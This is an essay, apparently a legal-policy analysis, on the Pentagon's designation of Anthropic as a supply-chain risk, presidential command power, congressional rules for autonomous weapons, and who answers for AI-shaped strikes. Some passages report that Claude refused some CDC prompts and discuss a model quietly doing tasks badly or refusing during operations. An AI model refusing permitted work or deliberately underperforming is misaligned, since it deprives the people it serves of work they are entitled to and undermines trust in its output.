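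On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the question under this statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges therefore said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

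Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in defense work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two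 days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

Neither court decided what a president's command authority entitles him to demand from a supplier.

### The government's case and the company's

Trump based his argument on command from the start, writing on 27 February that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the court order in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said military authority and operational control belong to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

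The government also had a practical worry. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", when troops were relying on it. He added on CNBC in November that a supplier whose terms rule out weapons development is a risk to a department whose other suppliers develop weapons. The restrictions he described were broader than the two that Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

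Amodei accepted in his statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The company argued that a seller may decline uses for which it considers its product unsafe. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that "existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

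Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane for loads it has not tested without anyone thinking it commands the air force. A developer that has seen its model make mistakes is in a similar position. Whether surveillance law is out of date is a political question, which elected officials have a better claim to answer. Still, a company does not have to sell a product for every use the law does not forbid.

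The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the parties were mostly arguing about who would decide on those uses later. Neither that statement nor Directive 3000.09 binds the next Secretary of Defense, who could revise the directive.

### Refusing to sell, limiting use and switching a system off

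When Hegseth spoke of a "veto", he conflated three things that affect command authority very differently. A supplier can refuse to sell a system, limit its use by contract, or keep the ability to switch it off.

A company that refuses to sell to the military leaves the President's command authority intact, because he commands the armed forces and the company has disobeyed no order. Harry Truman tested how far wartime command extends into private industry in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would cut off arms for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. Congress has since kept the Defense Production Act in force, but a president who uses it relies on power granted by Congress, and it is unclear whether the act could force a company to supply software without its usual restrictions.

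A sudden withdrawal would be a harder case. If a supplier ended its service during a battle, commanders might have to abandon an attack they were authorized to order. Either a notice period or a second supplier largely solves this problem.

A contractual limit restricts what commanders may do with one product, but only because the government agreed to it. The United States accepts similar terms when an ally lets American aircraft use an airfield but forbids certain strikes from it. The President can still order those strikes from somewhere else, and the ally does not command American pilots. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Breaking the limits would not make an officer's order less valid within the chain of command, although the government might face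 a claim for breach of contract.

Contract details can change this. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California identified this as his basis for claiming that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that the company had sought any operational restrictions beyond its usage policies.

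The government would have a serious complaint if a contract required commanders to get an AI company's permission before delegating firing decisions to its model. For example, the commander of a base under attack by hundreds of drones might want Claude to direct the interceptors without waiting for her to approve each shot. If she had to call the company first, the employee who answered would have effective authority over part of the base's defense. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance on an exception for missile defense, or by letting the commander act first and handling any legal dispute afterward.

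A private company's ability to switch off a military AI system directly affects command authority, because someone outside the chain of command could stop forces from carrying out a lawful order. The President could fire a general who did this, but not a software engineer at the company. NSPM-11's ban on disabling systems therefore addresses the right problem, even if its wording is untidy.

Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model after delivering it to the Pentagon. In March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He filed a second declaration a week later without that claim, and the government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The companies whose cloud servers run the model may be better able to interrupt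 it, so the Pentagon's contracts with them deserve at least as much attention as its contract with Anthropic.

The government's remaining concern was the next version of the model. Developers can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal during an operation could stop work much as an off switch would, without anyone at the company deciding to stop it at the time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority, in giving weight to this risk, relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability to push updates, and earlier cases in which the model had refused government tasks.

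Those refusals are modest evidence of a threat to combat operations. In the incident the government repeatedly cited in San Francisco, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model and controls when to install it. But tests can miss a rare refusal, and they are even less likely to catch a model that does a task badly without refusing it. That is a good reason to test every supplier's large models thoroughly and keep another system available. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

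The "any lawful use" order is harder to defend as a protection of command, because it targets contractual limits, which usually don't change who is in command. The better argument for it is that elected officials, not companies, should decide which military uses of AI to allow. But the order sets no limits of its own. Its clause gives the Secretary more power over suppliers but does nothing to keep an officer in control of a weapon. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, so a supplier that has accepted the clause would have no contractual ground to object if the Pentagon put its model in a weapon that nobody supervises.

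## Whether Congress can require a human decision

Most of the rules that now require human judgment over American weapons are executive policy. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, says Pentagon directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. A statute would be more durable, because a president cannot repeal it alone. But presidents have claimed that some decisions about how to fight are theirs alone and that Congress cannot regulate them. If choosing how a weapon selects its targets is one of those decisions, a law requiring a person to approve every strike would be unconstitutional.

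### Little v. Barreme and Youngstown

Two Supreme Court cases come closest to settling whether Congress or the President prevails when a rule for the armed forces affects how they fight.

*Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from the undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed and seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had left a French port in the Caribbean. The Supreme Court made him pay damages. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the President might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had specified which seizures it allowed, and a presidential order could not make other seizures lawful.

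The decision helps Congress's case, but it concerned merchant ships, and the Constitution separately lets Congress make rules on "Captures on Land and Water". A president's lawyers could therefore argue that it has no bearing on how American forces attack an enemy.

*Youngstown* (1952) is the case in which the Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have adopted as a framework, sorts presidential actions into three categories:

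- If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
- If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies Congress any control over it.

Jackson added that Congress's rules for the forces might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions".

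The use of autonomous weapons now falls mostly in the second category. Congress has asked for reports on these weapons without clearly approving or banning their use, although a president could argue that it approved them by funding them. If Congress required human approval, a strike without it would fall in the third category. The President would then need to show that the Constitution gives that decision to him alone.

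### How much of command belongs to the President alone

The executive branch made the claim in its broadest form after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that Congress "lacks authority under Article I to set the terms and conditions" on which the President controls wartime operations. The department later withdrew the opinion, which was about interrogating prisoners, but Mansour, in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (2026), considers its arguments still operative.

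The narrower claim that Congress may not direct battles and campaigns has much more support. It would be hard to run a war if Congress could do so. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with the command of the forces or "the conduct of campaigns". William Howard Taft, a former president, said in 1916 that Congress could not order the army to fight a battle on a certain plan.

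The law professor Saikrishna Prakash rejects even the narrower version. In a 2008 article that Mansour quotes, he suggests that the office of commander in chief "does not imply any exclusive [military] powers". In his view, the President may issue general orders and rules where Congress has made none, but must yield once it legislates. There is some historical support for this view, since the title is older than the Constitution and the Continental Congress expected George Washington to follow its instructions when it gave him the title in 1775.

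But Washington worked for that Congress, which had appointed him and could dismiss him. The Constitution gave the same title to a president who does not owe his office to Congress, and did not say he had to follow Congress's directions. If Congress could direct him in everything, the Commander in Chief Clause would do little more than put him in charge until Congress passed a law. Prakash's defenders can reply that this is a lot of power, since Congress legislates slowly, the President can veto its bills, and Congress cannot give supreme command to anyone else. That reply is a good defense of rules written before a war, but a poor defense of a law that dictates where a fleet sails the next day.

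Mansour, a lawyer and Marine, takes a position between these two. Mansour argues from the constitutional text and early American history that Congress may enact standing rules of engagement for how the forces operate in any campaign. The President would keep a core of discretion over command and over how to carry out the rules. Mansour compares this with the federal courts, which Congress regulates extensively although it cannot regulate a core of judicial power.

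The position is most vulnerable at the edge of that core. Rules of engagement govern when a soldier may fire, so a president can plausibly argue that issuing them is an exercise of command and that he has to change them as the fighting changes. Mansour also accepts departmentalism, the doctrine that the President has an independent duty to interpret the Constitution. A president who sincerely thought a statutory rule invaded his core power could then decline to follow it. Mansour acknowledges that expansive presidential interpretations have historically prevailed, and points to Congress's control of money, investigations and oversight as other ways to influence operations. That is realistic, but a statute requiring a human decision offers weak protection if the President it restrains also decides whether it is valid.

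### A law requiring a person to approve every lethal engagement

Suppose Congress barred American forces from using lethal force against any target unless a person had approved that engagement. The rule would apply to every commander in every war. The President could still choose the enemy, objectives, targets and timing, and approve any number of attacks.

Congress's best argument for requiring a human decision would be that the law leaves the decision within the chain of command and only requires a person there to make it. Congress already uses the War Crimes Act, the criminal ban on torture and the Uniform Code of Military Justice to limit how soldiers fight. Prakash's reading would clearly allow such a law, and Mansour's probably would.

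Another scholar, Daniel Maurer, has proposed a test that gives a less certain answer. According to Mansour, Maurer would generally leave discretionary operational decisions to the President but let Congress regulate decisions that carry out legal obligations. Requiring human approval could belong in either group. Congress would call it a way to ensure that someone applies the law of war to each target, while the President would call the choice between an automatic and a manual mode an ordinary operational decision.

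The President's case would be strongest during an attack on American forces. If 300 drones were approaching a base, its crew could not approve each shot in time, and soldiers might die because the crew obeyed the statute. The power to repel a sudden attack is the war power that the Framers most clearly meant the President to have, and he could well win even in Jackson's third category. An exemption for missile and drone defense would therefore make the statute more sensible and much less vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

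The jammed anti-ship drone is a harder case. Its operators cannot approve a target once they have lost contact, so the law would forbid the drone's search mode in the kind of battle the Navy built it for. The President would argue that Congress had taken away a tactic in the middle of a war. Congress would probably have the better argument, because it passed the law before the war and could have refused to fund the drone.

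Even if the law were valid, a court might never apply it. The owner of the Flying Fish could sue Captain Little, but a court would probably dismiss a similar suit today. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it considered the decision to strike a political question. So the approval rule would have to work mainly through officers and their lawyers. An officer told to switch a weapon to an unapproved mode could cite a statute, which is harder to disregard than a policy, although the Justice Department might advise her that the statute did not bind the President in that case.

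### A law that only denies money

The Constitution forbids the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. If Congress refuses to pay for an autonomous anti-ship drone, the President has no such drone to command, and it is hard to see how his command power could entitle him to one.

Congress can also stop military operations by cutting off their funds. In 1973 it passed a law barring funds for combat in Indochina after 15 August. Richard Nixon signed it, and the bombing of Cambodia ended on the cutoff date.

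However, Congress can write a spending law as a rule about tactics. A ban on funding drones that select their own targets decides what equipment the forces have. But a ban on funding drone operations unless a person approves each target has nearly the same effect as directly requiring that approval, and a president would raise the same objection to it. Putting a rule in a spending law does not cure a constitutional defect. Congress used a rider to a spending bill in 1867 when it tried to route all military orders through General Grant.

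Software makes the safer kind of spending law, a ban on buying autonomous weapons, less effective. The Pentagon could comply by buying a drone that needs human approval for each target, then later install an update that removes that requirement. The update might cost very little. To prevent this, Congress would have to deny money for developing, installing and operating the software too, which would bring the law closer to regulating tactics. Many spending limits also expire with the annual bill that contains them.

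### What Congress has already required

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to report what it is doing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these demands through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy.

The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon has quietly finished the update that Donald Trump ordered in June 2026, some members of Congress should therefore know about it. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that skipped the senior review under a waiver.

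Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The Pentagon must describe the weapon, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. This partly fills a gap in the directive, which doesn't mention telling Congress. Basumallik and colleagues would also require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, since a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later annual reports.

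The same act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A powerful targeting tool used by a few dozen officers could be excluded. Another provision sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI. The committee's report, due by 31 January 2027, must propose safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making".

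None of these provisions requires a person to approve a strike.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more demanding text on 10 June 2026. Its version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers military AI and autonomy in several sections:

- Section 917 would establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and section 921 deals with responsibilities for uncrewed systems.
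- Section 1048 concerns oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement.
- Section 1642 concerns security standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.
- Section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and on acquiring AI.
- Section 1649 calls for an assessment of whether using AI erodes the skills of military personnel.
- Section 1653 is headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense".

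According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a repository for reports of failures and near misses.

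Read strictly, these rules could ban a drone that nobody can contact after launch, though the directive permits such drones. The Pentagon might answer that a timer to disarm the drone counts as a way of stopping it.

The bill would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would turn the fiscal 2025 policy statement into a ban, although it would not cover the software that warns the President of an attack. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

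Despite its restrictions, the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. If Congress endorses these weapons in this way, a president who uses one that has passed the statutory review can claim to be acting in Jackson's first category.

The bill also does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and Basumallik and colleagues think this makes it unclear whether the waiver would survive. An official normally cannot waive a statutory duty without permission from Congress, so the waiver might be invalid for the parts of the review that become law. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, since the Pentagon will be tempted to use the waiver in an emergency, when there is no time to debate whether it is valid.

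The House text would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating a use of force. The Pentagon would decide how closely those people must supervise.

Several members have proposed stricter or simpler rules. MeriTalk reports that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would keep ultimate authority over certain uses of force with a designated human commander. In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches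 could comply. The bill's other main requirement, which is stronger, is that for five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. That kind of independent check might have saved the school in Minab. Missile defense would be exempt.

Representative Jill Tokuda's proposal, the House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, comes closest to a general rule requiring human approval. A service member could operate a weapon to use force only if a human had approved the decision to operate it, though the Secretary of Defense could waive this requirement. Approving the use of a weapon does not necessarily mean approving its target, so an officer could arguably satisfy the rule by approving the launch of a drone that searches for targets.

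The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes later work on a negotiated text. News searches in early December 2026 found no final version, so any of these provisions could still be changed or dropped.

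### The case for a five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* that Congress should set a minimum standard now. Adding human oversight becomes much harder once the Pentagon buys a weapon, because the program gains supporters, commanders come to depend on the weapon, and the military adapts its doctrine to it.

The group accepts that autonomy has military value, especially when the enemy has cut communications, but argues that it is most useful in the conditions where errors are most dangerous. Operators have little time to notice a mistake when a system acts quickly, and they cannot correct one if communications are lost. A system that learns from data may also confidently misidentify objects in a place unlike the one it was trained on, without warning its operator.

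The group's main proposal is a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before a weapon makes an autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the delay, and the law would exclude defensive systems that have to react faster. The group also wants AI suppliers to document their systems' tests, training data and known failures before they win a contract.

A fixed number has advantages over "appropriate" because engineers can build it into a weapon, testers can check it, and investigators can later find a commander's decision to waive it. The exclusion and the waiver remove most of the President's constitutional objection, because they cover the cases in which delay could lead to American deaths.

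But in five seconds an operator could stop only an obvious mistake, such as a weapon aimed at an ambulance she can see on her screen. She could not discover that a database is out of date. The West Point cadets had longer than that just to identify an aircraft. If the enemy has jammed the link, she cannot intervene at all. Commanders might then waive the delay for every long-range drone, exempting the weapons that worry the group most.

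The rule would be more useful as a minimum for moving targets, combined with a much longer check for fixed ones.

### Who may create an Autonomous Warfare Command

Pete Hegseth has created Project Agincourt to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's leaders plan to send the President their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to the memo that Vincent obtained.

The President can probably establish the command itself without a new law. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorization, but according to National Law Review, section 161 of Title 10 already lets the President establish one, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019 supports the second account. The Senate would still have to confirm the new command's four-star commander.

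Hegseth wants budget powers like those of Special Operations Command, which can buy some of its own equipment, and these may require legislation. Section 917 of the Senate bill would provide a separate budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing, but less power to buy weapons than Hegseth wants. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the provision's prospects look weak. The project's leaders have written that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

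Under the Senate version, the new command would train forces, write doctrine and employ its systems through the other combatant commands, according to Liang. The Pacific commander could therefore still control an anti-ship drone in the Pacific. The new command's testing power is more worrying, because a command created to field large numbers of drones quickly would have a strong reason to pass them, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds. Congress could let the command run its own trials but have that office decide whether the drones pass.

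### Uncrewed forces and the War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is supposed to limit how long a president may keep striking, which a law requiring human approval of strikes would not do. A president who sends American forces into "hostilities" without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves their involvement, the president must then end it within 60 days, or 90 if the extra time is needed to withdraw them safely. The resolution does not define "hostilities."

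The Obama administration used that gap in 2011. When the air campaign over Libya passed the 60-day limit, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that it did not amount to hostilities, although American drones were still firing missiles at targets there. He argued that the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the United States was using modest means.

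The Trump administration made a similar argument about the 2025 boat strikes. The 60 days ran out in early November, by which time the strikes had killed more than 60 people. Officials said the limit did not apply, because drones carried out most of the strikes and the people on the boats could not endanger American forces.

If an operation counts as hostilities only when it endangers Americans, a president can avoid the time limit by replacing crews with machines. A fleet of uncrewed ships and aircraft could attack another country for months, and Congress's control would weaken as the fleet exposed fewer Americans to danger. The Office of Legal Counsel has also considered danger to American personnel when deciding whether an operation is a "war" that the Constitution requires Congress to approve. Uncrewed forces could therefore weaken both the constitutional and the statutory limits.

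The executive branch can reasonably answer that Congress passed the resolution because of Vietnam, where presidents had committed hundreds of thousands of troops to a long war. The text refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and a drone with no one aboard is not obviously a member of those forces. Koh's argument also considered escalation and the scale of the attack, so a president who followed it could not treat a massive robotic bombardment as exempt just because no Americans were in danger.

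But the drafters in 1973 chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because they considered it broader, and one side can conduct hostilities against an enemy that cannot shoot back. Congress also has reasons to control war besides protecting troops. The country under attack may retaliate against an American embassy, a merchant ship or an ally, and its people die whether or not Americans are at risk. The risk to Americans can also change quickly. A president might begin with a few drones that the enemy cannot reach, and by the third month the enemy might have fired missiles at an American base.

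Requiring human approval of each strike would not solve this problem, because officers could approve thousands of strikes in a war Congress never voted on. Congress could instead define hostilities to include repeated lethal strikes by uncrewed systems, wherever their operators are. A president would probably veto that change. Nixon vetoed the original War Powers Resolution, which became law only because two-thirds of each house voted to override him.

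## Who answers for a strike that an AI system shaped

A rule that a person must approve a strike has little force if nobody has to answer for breaking it. Different people can be held responsible for the same strike in different ways, some of which require an accuser to prove much more than others do.

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What an accuser must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
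| Political | The President and the officials he appoints | Nothing in particular, as long as enough voters or legislators disapprove | Lost election, dismissal, impeachment |
| Disciplinary | Service members and civilian employees | A breach of duty, often through carelessness | Reprimand, loss of command, discharge |
| Criminal | Any individual | A defined offense, usually with proof of what the person knew or intended | Prison |
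| State | The United States as a country | A breach of international law by its forces or officials | Apology, compensation |

These kinds of responsibility are independent of one another. A country can owe compensation for a strike even if no individual committed a crime, and a general can lose her command over a strike that broke no law. NSPM-11's accountability clause, which covers matters such as surveillance and free speech, adds no accountability for unlawful strikes.

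### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that her forces commit, even if she did not order them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known modern version. The United States has not joined the court. In outline, a military commander is guilty if:

1. she had effective control over forces that committed a crime under the statute
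2. she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to
3. she failed to take reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish it, and the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers said American attacks had cut him off from his units. An American military commission sentenced him to death anyway, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand.

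Americans later applied a more lenient standard to one of their own officers. In 1971 a court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The judge instructed the jury that Medina was responsible for his men's crimes only if he had actually known about them, and the jury acquitted him. The Uniform Code of Military Justice still has no general offense of command responsibility, so prosecutors would normally charge an American commander for her own misconduct, such as dereliction of duty.

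Each element of the doctrine assumes that the subordinates are people. A commander can learn that her soldiers are shooting prisoners, order them to stop and have them court-martialed. *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons* observes that the law was based on the idea that humans select targets and order their destruction, and asks whether it can adequately regulate autonomous weapons. A targeting program that mislabels a building has committed no crime. If the officer who relied on it made an honest mistake, she probably hasn't committed a war crime either, in which case her commander had no crime to prevent.

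### A strike on a bakery

Suppose American forces are bombing a country that builds attack drones in small workshops. A program flags a building in a crowded district as one of these workshops, with 91 percent confidence, because it is hot at night and trucks arrive before dawn. A major with delegated authority approves the target, a lieutenant launches the missile, and 40 people die in what turns out to be a commercial bakery. The major had two days to check, and a business directory would have identified the building. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) begins with a similar hypothetical, in which a system flags a facility in a busy neighborhood as a weapons store.

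The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target. The attack violated this requirement because nobody used the two days to verify the target. The mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful.

The lieutenant probably faces the least legal risk. Under American military law, obeying an order is a defense unless she knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. She could not tell that the order was unlawful from coordinates on a screen. She would be in serious trouble if her camera had shown families queuing for bread and she had fired without reporting it.

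The major's liability depends on what she knew or suspected when she approved the strike. If she knew the building was a bakery, she committed murder and a war crime. If she suspected it and approved the strike anyway, she was reckless. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. If it never occurred to her to doubt the program, the realistic charge is dereliction of duty, which covers neglect. A very careless failure to check might also support a charge of involuntary manslaughter.

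A charge of dereliction requires a duty, though, so written review procedures make it possible to punish people who ignore them. If an order required comparing every fixed target with public sources, the prosecutor only has to show that the major skipped that step. Without such an order, the major can say that she reviewed the recommendation as everyone did. Australian commanders could make the same argument because, according to The Cove, their published doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to an officer who acts on an AI recommendation.

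The general who commands the operation could be charged in two ways. Command responsibility would require a crime by the major, so it fails if the major was merely careless. The general might still be guilty of dereliction if she knew or should have known that the program confused ovens with workshop furnaces, or that her officers were approving its targets without checking them. Three earlier reports of bombed bakeries would be strong evidence. If no such report reached her, a prosecutor would have to prove that a competent commander would have found out.

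In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) asks who is responsible when privately designed systems shape the use of force "upstream" of the battlefield. A criminal case against the program's developer would be hard to bring. To be an accomplice, an engineer would generally have to intend to help with an unlawful attack. Knowing that the model sometimes errs is not enough, since every supplier knows that. A company that hid bad test results from the Pentagon could face a fraud case. That would punish the company for deceiving its customer but give nothing to the victims' families.

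If the developer did disclose the problem, the company has a stronger defense against blame, but the officers have a weaker one. Once a manual warns that the model misidentifies hot buildings, the general can no longer claim that the error was unforeseeable.

Families of people killed in such a strike would probably lose in an American court. Relatives of those killed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's air defense system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It relied on a law that keeps the government immune from claims over wartime combat, and held that the companies owed no duty of care to people the military perceived as enemies. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share the government's protection.

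The United States itself is easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which it has joined, a country answers for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The families' government would not have to decide whether the major or the general was to blame. It would still have to show that the attack broke the law, and would usually need American consent to bring a case before an international court. Washington paid $61.8 million for the victims of the airliner in a 1996 settlement without admitting liability.

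Responsibility is harder to assign when an ally is involved. If a partner country supplied the program and its analysts had studied the bakery, both governments could blame each other. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane (2026) asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom.

### The President after Trump v. United States

The President ordered the campaign but had never heard of the bakery. To be criminally liable for the strike, he must at least have known that his forces were attacking civilians, or that officers were using a program likely to make them do so, and let it continue. Even with proof of that, American prosecutors probably could not convict him.

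In Trump v. United States (2024), which arose from Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The majority distinguished three situations:

- For acts within the President's "conclusive and preclusive" constitutional authority, which Congress cannot regulate, immunity is absolute.
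- For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors must show that the case would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch.
- For unofficial acts he has none.

Courts may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. Chief Justice John Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering" with extreme hypotheticals, but did not explain why her example was wrong.

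An order to bomb a foreign country is plainly an official act. Roberts listed commanding the armed forces among the President's duties, but the Court did not have to decide whether every military order gets absolute immunity. The answer depends on how much of the command power belongs to the President alone, which is unsettled. A prosecutor could argue that the President's power over unlawful strikes isn't exclusive, because the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and punish "Offences against the Law of Nations". The argument is reasonable, but even if it succeeded, the prosecutor would still have to overcome the presumption of immunity.

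The Justice Department holds that nobody may prosecute a sitting president. Since Nixon v. Fitzgerald (1982), presidents have also had absolute immunity from civil damages claims over their official acts. The International Criminal Court does not recognize immunity for heads of state and claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, but the United States rejects its jurisdiction over Americans.

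The ruling did not extend the President's immunity to his subordinates. An officer who carried out a plainly criminal order could not rely on it, although the President could pardon her for any federal offense. In 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one convicted of murder and the other awaiting trial. If Congress made it a crime to use an autonomous weapon without human approval, the law would restrain officers more effectively than it would restrain the President who gave them the order.

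That leaves political responsibility. Congress can remove a president without proving any crime, but it has never removed one, and it has been reluctant to impeach over military operations. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment against Richard Nixon for secretly bombing Cambodia.

### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of machines that learn cannot fully predict or control what the machines do, so it may be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine is pointless. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to weapons three years later. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so an army should not use a weapon if no one can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

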